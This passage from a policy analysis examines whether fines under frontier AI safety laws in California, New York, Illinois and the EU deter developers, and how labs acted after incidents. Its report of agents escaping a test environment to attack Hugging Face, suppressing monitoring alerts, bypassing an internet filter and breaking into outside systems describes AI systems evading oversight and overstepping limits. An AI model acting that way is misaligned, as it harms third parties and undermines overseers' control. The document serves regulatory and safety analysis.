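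Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has given real power to the senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

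In all three states, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a model report and disclose incidents, but these statutes set no fine if it doesn't. For that company, the rules are close to the bare obligations that Galbiati and Vertova tested, although other laws may apply.

### Europe's percentage fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines under the EU AI Act at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it can impose a fine for breaking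 the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholding information, supplying misleading answers, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model.

The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* explains that the Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, and that the cap on fines depends on the whole group's turnover. A lab with $1 billion in revenue that belongs to a $300 billion group therefore risks a fine of up to $9 billion, instead of the $30 million cap that would apply if only its own revenue counted.

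| Law | Who can seek or impose the main fine | Maximum | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
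| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

### Following a plan and reaching a standard

None of the three states sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and breaks the law if it doesn't follow them. This is still more than Britain's modern slavery law requires. But a developer that promises to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons violates SB 53 if it skips the test, while a rival that promised only to consider such tests may be able to release a similar untested model legally.

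A company can also change its promise. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but no regulator has to approve the change. If a promised test would delay a release at a cost of $100 million, the company may be able to avoid the delay and still comply with the law by withdrawing the promise and accepting some criticism.

New York's legislature originally passed a bill that banned developers from releasing any model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended act contains no such ban.

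The EU AI Act comes closer to setting a standard of conduct. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, to assess and mitigate those risks and to provide adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can therefore judge a company's safeguards as well as whether it kept its promises, although the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

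### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. An executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then proposed a national framework, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already displace some state laws. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). As of 2 December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

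The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. It would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of the three state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, and her party will control both houses from January.

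Another House proposal would freeze state AI laws for three years. White House opposition has also helped to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah, which died in the state senate after the administration wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

This uncertainty weakens deterrence before a law takes effect. If a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Congress will displace the Illinois audit rule before 2028, and that breaking the rule would otherwise bring a certain $1 million fine, its expected fine is only $600,000.

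### How many violations one mistake makes

None of the state laws defines a "violation", so courts may have to decide how to count them. For example, they may have to decide how many violations a developer commits if it releases a model after skipping three tests that its framework promised, publishes a report claiming that it ran them, and sells the model for 90 days. The figures in the New York column are based on the assumption that every violation after the first carries the penalty for later violations.

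| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release as a whole | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each skipped test | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each skipped test, plus the false report | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each skipped test on each day of sale | 270 | $270 million | $808 million |

Courts seem least likely to count each day as a separate violation. SB 53 does not set its maximum penalty per day, as the Clean Air Act does. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 for each day that a large developer operates without filing a required disclosure statement, which suggests their legislators wrote in a daily penalty where they wanted one. A court could more easily treat a skipped test and a false report as separate violations, because the statutes list breaking the framework and making a misleading statement separately.

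It is also unclear when New York's higher maximum for a "subsequent" violation applies. If "subsequent" means committed after a court has already penalised the company, all four violations in the third method would count as first violations, and the maximum total would fall from $10 million to $4 million. All these figures are maximums, since the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

### When a fine outweighs a delay

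Suppose the tests in a developer's framework would delay a release and cost the company $100 million in profit. A single $1 million fine could not deter it from skipping them, even if the fine were certain, because the company would still gain $99 million. To cancel out the gain, California would need to prove 100 violations and obtain the maximum fine for each. If the company had only a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined for all its violations, there would need to be 400 of them for the expected fines to equal the gain.

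For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The expected fine is at least as large as the cost of a $100 million delay if the chance of paying the maximum is at least 100/600, or about 17 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Cost of the delay | California violations needed, fines certain | California violations needed, one-in-four chance | New York violations needed, fines certain | Chance of a $600 million EU fine needed |
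|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.2% |
| $10 million | 10 | 40 | 4 | 1.7% |
| $100 million | 100 | 400 | 34 | 16.7% |
| $500 million | 500 | 2,000 | 168 | 83.3% |
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 4,000 | 334 | Even a certain fine is too small |

Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A developer that expects to gain more than that from an early release would release early even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine. The cap is an even smaller share of current revenue if the developer is growing and the Commission bases the cap on the previous year's turnover. If turnover triples from $20 billion to $60 billion in the year the developer breaks the rules, the maximum fine is still $600 million, or less than four days of current revenue.

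Actual fines may be lower still, as they were for American polluters. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $60 million rather than $600 million. That could not deter a violation worth $100 million to a company, even if the company were certain to be fined.

Earlier versions of the state laws had higher maximum fines. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's amendment lowered its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost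 $500 million in computing, those maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. Even then, no single fine for a first violation under any of these versions would have outweighed a delay costing $100 million. The cuts matter more for duties that cost less to meet. If a violation saves a company $5 million, a $10 million fine deters it when the chance of paying is at least one in two, but a $1 million fine would be too small even if it were certain.

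The state fines can still deter violations of duties that cost little to meet. If an incident report takes $50,000 of staff time to prepare, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine for not filing it amounts to an expected fine of $100,000, twice the cost of the report. California exempts these reports from public records requests and publishes only anonymised totals, so filing one should not cause much embarrassment. A company may still fear that a report will lead to an investigation, which would add to the cost of filing.

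### Powers other than fines

The three state laws leave other legal duties in place, so a developer can face much larger risks under general law. For example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 under public nuisance and unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general asked for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

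Like an order to install the missing filter, an order to surrender the profits from a violation deters little if detection is unlikely. But an injunction that takes the model off the market can cost more than the violation earned. If the model makes $10 million a day, a 40-day suspension costs $400 million, and a one-in-four chance of that loss is just enough to offset a $100 million gain from releasing early.

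Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider if it refuses. If a developer earned a quarter of its $20 billion turnover in the EU, all of it from one model, withdrawing that model for more than about 44 days would cost more revenue than the maximum fine. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers details such as owners and contacts, and neither law makes a safety review a condition of filing.

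Information demands raise p. The Commission can require documents and access to a model, and Illinois's auditors will be able to compare a company's internal records with its framework. State officials can also use their general powers, as California's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But raising p from 10 to 80 percent would add only $700,000 to the expected cost of a violation with a $1 million fine. Better detection matters more when it can lead to a court order or a percentage fine.

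Employees may be the most likely source of such information. California and Illinois protect staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and must share their reports with directors every quarter. In California, these employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

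The whistleblower protections have gaps. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing the bill, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. The special protections in California and Illinois also do not cover engineers whose jobs do not involve safety incidents, who would have to rely on their state's general whistleblower law.

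## What frontier developers have done under voluntary and binding rules

The states' fines are too small to explain why a developer would delay a profitable release or stop a training run, so such steps are evidence of some other motive. Published promises are weaker evidence, because developers give up little by making them and many predate the laws.

### Pledges to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking a commitment, and the government set up no system to check on them.

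Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in each company's publications up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four, though it had signed only five months before that cutoff.

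The results varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test the model for every type of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
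| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises that every company kept cost little or helped its business. A report on what a model can do works much like advertising, and every company earned the point for taking part in a forum because all of them belonged to the same government consortium. Compliance starts to cost money when safety staff can block a launch or control a budget, and few companies showed that theirs could.

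On average, companies scored only 17 percent for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero. Missing documentation does not prove that a company broke its promise, since it may guard its weights well without disclosing how. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for the 34 percent average on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because a company has to advertise a reward for anyone to claim it.

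The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the rest. Companies that signed in the first round scored higher than those that signed later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already fitted the pledges better. King and Lenox could compare member chemical makers with non-members and with the members' own past emissions. The White House study has neither comparison, so some of the compliance it found may have required no extra effort.

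### Safety frameworks and the European code

Many of the same companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52 percent. Companies generally did not say what level of capability would make them pause development.

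These scores measure what companies wrote, and a firm with a vague framework may still behave carefully. But California holds each developer to the framework it writes, so vague wording leaves the state less to enforce.

The European Union offered developers a code of practice in 2025 as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. By August, the European Commission listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

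The Act still binds Meta, so the refusal does not mean that Meta intended to break the law. Signing gives a developer a clearer way to satisfy the Commission, so a company might well sign only to reduce its legal risk rather than from a sense of duty. xAI's partial signature is a little more informative, because the company accepted the safety obligations while rejecting the chapters on copyright and transparency.

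### Publishing a framework under SB 53

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the largest American developers had already published some form of safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. For these companies, the cost (c) of publishing one under the law was probably small, since they could adapt an existing document.

Anthropic met the deadline with a new document. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, published in December 2025, described how the company would assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the law.

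Using two separate documents lets a developer put the promises it is sure of keeping in the one the state enforces, and more ambitious promises in one it can abandon with less legal risk. SB 53 still forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the second document can still have legal consequences. But judging the law by the number of frameworks published would miss any promises that companies moved to the second document.

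Companies' positions on SB 53 are also a poor guide to how they will behave under it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while Meta and OpenAI at first lobbied against it, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, players who had voted for the mild law obeyed it no more than those who had voted against it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work. The group said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them.

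OpenAI denied it, saying that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work by itself for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model's safety report had clarified it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). California's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

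The case shows how a developer can lower the cost of complying by interpreting its own promise. OpenAI wrote the framework, decided what the unclear passage meant, and announced its reading in the report that accompanied the release. If a court accepted that reading, OpenAI would have complied without having to build the extra safeguards. If the court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken a mild law when obeying it might have delayed a product, as simple deterrence theory predicts. OpenAI did not comply at a cost greater than the expected fine under either reading.

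### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what it did while testing models. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the escape only days later, when Hugging Face reported the attack.

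California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from the models during testing and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its tests closely. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

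Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

The complaint doesn't cite SB 53 on its title page or mention it in its opening paragraphs. Bonta could still rely on it within the first claim, because a business practice can be "unlawful" by breaking another statute. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies would fit SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

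Bonta seeks a court order, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. As under SB 53, the total depends on how the court counts violations. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of them, or $5 billion if the court instead counted each of a million customers whom OpenAI had misled. The requested court order may matter more than the smaller sum. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, it would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments.

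OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta disputes the last point. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the company reduced the state's chance of finding violations (p) while publicly promising openness. However, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a company determined to hide its failures would be unlikely to volunteer that.

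No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if Bonta proves that OpenAI missed warnings, he will not have shown that its executives weighed the cost of better monitoring against a likely fine. Engineers may have overlooked the warnings, or reported them to managers who did not act.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). European enforcement can explain little of what happened before the attack, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

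### Pauses that no fine compelled

After the attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This form of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, an agent in another training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused tool use by its most capable models in training and testing, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

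In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. By the end of August, it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

These steps probably cost far more than a state fine. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, a two-week delay would cost about $190 million in revenue. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

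But no statute required these pauses. Unless a company's own framework did, they went beyond the rules, so they were over-compliance rather than excess compliance. If self-interest does not explain them, they can still show how strong a developer's other motives are.

Self-interest could explain much of the decision to pause. If a pause reduces the chance of another serious attack by ten percentage points, and such an attack would cost the company $2 billion in damages, lost business and court orders, the pause saves $200 million on average, so an executive who cared only about money would accept its $190 million cost.

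The states had also begun to press OpenAI before it announced the August pause. In a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), state attorneys general criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was secure. They demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them responsibly, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states took part, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama began its own consumer protection investigation later that month.

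OpenAI may have had a legal duty to review its models. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta approved the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to examine each model's safety and security.

The table lists the explanations that compete with duty for each step, and the kind of evidence that would favour duty over them.

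| Step | Rival explanations | What would point to duty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Technical need to repair the test environment; the states' demands; fear of damages | Executives kept training on hold after engineers had finished the repairs and lawyers saw no further risk |
| OpenAI's wider September pause | Technical need; fear of stricter legislation; reputation after repeated incidents | The restrictions lasted after public attention had moved on |
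| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers' dislike of a model that exceeds its instructions; liability for the harm it does | Internal forecasts showed that a release would pay even after likely claims and lost customers |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations | Technical need; liability for further break-ins; its reputation as a cautious company | Anthropic stopped similar tests in which nothing had gone wrong |

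Technical need is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A company that can't keep its agents inside a test environment also can't trust the results of the test. It may have to stop to find out what went wrong, so stopping doesn't by itself show respect for safety rules.

More than one of these explanations may be true. An executive may feel responsible for the victims and also fear the attorney general. If a court ever orders the release of the minutes from the meetings about the pauses, they could show which concern led to the decision. Public statements can't show this, because a company benefits from saying it acted out of conscience even when it was forced to make the change.

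### A withdrawn pledge and late disclosures

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

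Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation for Anthropic's revision, since a pause would lose a company more business when rivals are close behind. Conditional cooperation fits just as well, since Anthropic may have seen no point in stopping alone while less careful developers took the lead. Legal caution is also possible, because a state or customer may hold a company to a published promise. All three would lead to the same revision.

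The two kinds of evidence from Anthropic are consistent. The company gave up a general promise to stop in future circumstances, then stopped particular activities for several weeks after they had gone wrong. The temporary halt could fix a known fault with limited sacrifice, whereas the old pledge could have meant an open-ended halt while competitors continued. Anthropic's conduct in August is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept the larger sacrifice.

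Companies have often been slow to disclose incidents, even though disclosure burdens them much less than a pause would. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to Bonta's complaint, but news of the breach did not appear until 23 September. AI companies often revealed such escapes weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

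The Australian delay may have come from slow detection, slow notification, or both. OpenAI failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so it may also have taken weeks to discover the earlier access. Once it knew, it might have waited to confirm the facts, on a lawyer's advice, or to avoid embarrassment. The date its staff first identified the breach would show how much of the delay came from each stage. A reporting deadline with a small fine could speed up notification, but it would not help if a company did not know what its agents had done.

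On 16 September, two months after the attack and during several state investigations, OpenAI published new rules for how it would disclose incidents. It said it would lean towards openness even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered. OpenAI's handling of later incidents can be checked against these rules. Given the timing, however, their publication does not show that OpenAI would have adopted them without outside pressure.

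### Customers, investors and staff

Reputation would be a powerful motive if these incidents drove customers away, but the available figures don't show whether they did. A report in August put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of close to $70 billion. The figures may not measure the same thing, and neither comes from audited accounts, but they give no sign of a collapse in sales after the July attack.

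Growth alone doesn't show that OpenAI lost nothing. Suppose a developer's annual revenue would have risen from $40 billion to $64 billion without an incident, but rises to $60 billion with one. Its revenue has grown by half, but is $4 billion a year lower than it would have been. Measuring the loss requires estimating what revenue would have been without the incident, and in an industry growing this fast, a small error in that estimate can hide a large loss.

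A shortage of computing power can hide the damage too. If a developer has more customers than it can serve, it can replace each one who leaves with another who is waiting, and its revenue stays the same. The loss may appear only once capacity catches up with demand.

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it disclosed the attack in July, so an event study like the one of British financial firms was not possible. Private funding rounds provide a price only occasionally, and investors negotiating that price also consider new models, revenue and competitors.

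California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Because the total was compiled by August, it must consist largely of money that investors had committed before they heard of the attack, so it is evidence of their eagerness to invest in AI but not of how they judged the breach.

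Customers may also have found no safer company to switch to. OpenAI has described the attack as a "warning shot" for the world and the underlying problem as common to every major lab. Customers who believe every major lab has the problem have less reason to leave, and the incidents at Anthropic make that easier to believe. The industry could still lose business if firms decide to use less AI, but a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic would not show that loss.

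Any fall in OpenAI's sales would be hard to trace to the Hugging Face hack, because customers may cancel over other allegations without having heard of it. In October, eight states sued the company over claims that ChatGPT had encouraged users to harm themselves or others. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI also faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in British Columbia, and that the province has sued it too.

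There is evidence that some staff are alarmed, but not yet that their alarm has measurably hurt developers. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Some evidently stayed despite their fears, and those who left may have had other reasons. Even if the number of resignations held steady, OpenAI might have had to pay more to keep people.

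The companies may hold better evidence. Business customers' contracts come up for renewal on different dates, most of which were set before anyone knew of the attack. A researcher could compare renewals just before the July disclosure with those just after it, and check whether banks and hospitals, which have more to fear from a security failure, left more often than other customers. The researcher could also compare the share of job offers that candidates turned down before and after the disclosure, and the pay it took to change their minds.

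## Which mechanisms carry over to frontier AI developers

We can better judge whether each mechanism would carry over by asking what it relied on where researchers found it, and whether the same conditions exist in frontier AI. Developers' conduct so far is a poor guide to how they would treat a binding standard, because it does not reveal their motives.

### The conditions behind each mechanism

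| Mechanism | What it relied on | Does that hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection after a violation | A regulator who deals with the same firms repeatedly and can see breaches | Contact is repeated, but much of the conduct is internal |
| A stated minimum | A clear figure that people could meet | Yes for deadlines and reports, no for "safe enough" |
| Expectations about others | Enough conditional cooperators and few visible violations | There are few rivals to watch, but each may gain by racing ahead |
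| Duty to obey | A modest cost and a duty that people already accepted | Plausible for paperwork, doubtful for long delays |
| Reputational loss | Victims who traded with the firm, and credible news | Yes for harm to customers, only weakly for harm to strangers |
| Employees' objections | Staff who know of a violation and can report it, refuse or leave | Skills are scarce, but legal protection is patchy |

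A regulator with five developers to oversee can monitor all of them as closely as the regulator in Harrington's model monitors known violators. But it also depends on them for information. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. It recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and adding specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can encourage box-ticking and quickly go out of date.

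Broad principles may weaken voluntary obedience, however. Some Bavarian church members paid exactly what they owed, but they could do so only because the church had sent them a schedule of the amounts due. An engineer told to make a model "safe and secure" has no comparable standard to meet, and her employer can claim to have done enough. The evidence on stated minimums applies better to precise duties, such as California's 15-day deadline for incident reports.

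Developers' conduct is also harder to observe than conduct in most of the original settings. An inspector can sample the water leaving a paper mill, but a failed safety test happens on the developer's own computers, where perhaps only its employees see it. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan, reports that many staff at two leading developers think their employers can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. These employees have the knowledge this mechanism depends on, though those who hold company shares would also lose money if a release were delayed.

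### Whether customers would punish a danger to strangers

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled developers who can sell safe or unsafe products and users who can consult the press before buying. Suppose a share f of users follow press reports that are right with probability q, and the rest buy regardless. A safe developer wins a fraction q of the press's followers, and an unsafe one wins 1 − q. If all users together are worth b, the model's payoffs imply that safety pays when

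f(2q − 1)b ≥ c.

Suppose a developer has customers worth $400 million and is considering a safety measure that costs $100 million. If every customer acts on press reports about safety, the measure pays for itself as long as the reports are right at least 62.5 percent of the time. If only a fifth of customers do, even perfectly accurate reports shift only $80 million of business, so the developer earns more by skipping the measure.

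Users in the model follow the press because an unsafe product hurts them. A bank that buys an AI coding tool has the same reason to care whether the tool will damage its systems, but much less reason to care whether a stranger could use the underlying AI to make a weapon. Reputation should therefore do more to prevent some losses of control than to prevent misuse by third parties.

Investors' reactions will at least be easier to measure now. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so economists can run an event study if a regulator finds that the company has broken a rule.

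### How competition changes conditional cooperation

Contributing in the public goods game cost a player the same whatever the others did, but in a race between AI developers, a rival's violation also increases how much a developer loses by obeying.

Suppose a law requires every developer to test a model for six weeks before releasing it. The wait costs a developer $20 million if all its rivals wait too, but $100 million if any of them skips the tests and takes its customers. If t is the chance that all of them obey, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

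c = 20t + 100(1 − t) = 100 − 80t.

If the expected fine, duty and reputation are together worth $40 million to the developer, it will obey only if t, the chance that all its rivals obey, is at least 75 percent. With four rivals who decide independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to obey. If each is only 80 percent likely, t falls to 41 percent and the expected cost of obeying rises to $67 million, so the developer skips the tests. Distrust therefore reduces compliance more here than in the laboratory. Credible assurance that rivals will obey can also save a developer far more than a small fine could cost it.

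Developers can't easily give one another that assurance in private. In September 2026, subscribers sued four leading companies, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. A statute that binds every developer could coordinate them without a private agreement.

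### A model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this problem as a game between two developers racing towards a breakthrough. Each round, both choose whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The two also share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, which is split equally if they tie. A developer that always works unsafely loses everything with a fixed probability, the risk of disaster.

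The table gives one developer's average payoff per round. Two safe developers each earn 1 from the market after paying for safety, plus 50 as their share of the prize. A lone unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100 and takes the whole prize, so it earns 150 from the prize and 2.4 from the market. Two unsafe developers each earn 75 from the prize and 2 from the market. If the risk of disaster is 60 percent, unsafe developers keep their earnings only 40 percent of the time.

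| Developer's choice | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 0.4 × (150 + 2.4) = 61 | 0.4 × (75 + 2) = 30.8 |

Unsafe work pays better whatever the rival does, yet both developers would earn more if both worked safely.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more, so they don't assume that developers work this out. When the prize is so large that market income hardly matters, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe work. That threshold is 33 percent here. But safe work spreads through the population only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. They call the range between those figures the dilemma zone, and regulation would help there.

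In the 2019 model, a developer found working unsafely also loses its market income for that round. This penalty barely matters when the prize is worth 150 a round and market income is 2.4. Han and colleagues found that in a short race the result stayed the same even if the offender lost its market income in every later round too. A penalty on current sales is similarly weak against a company that expects to dominate its industry.

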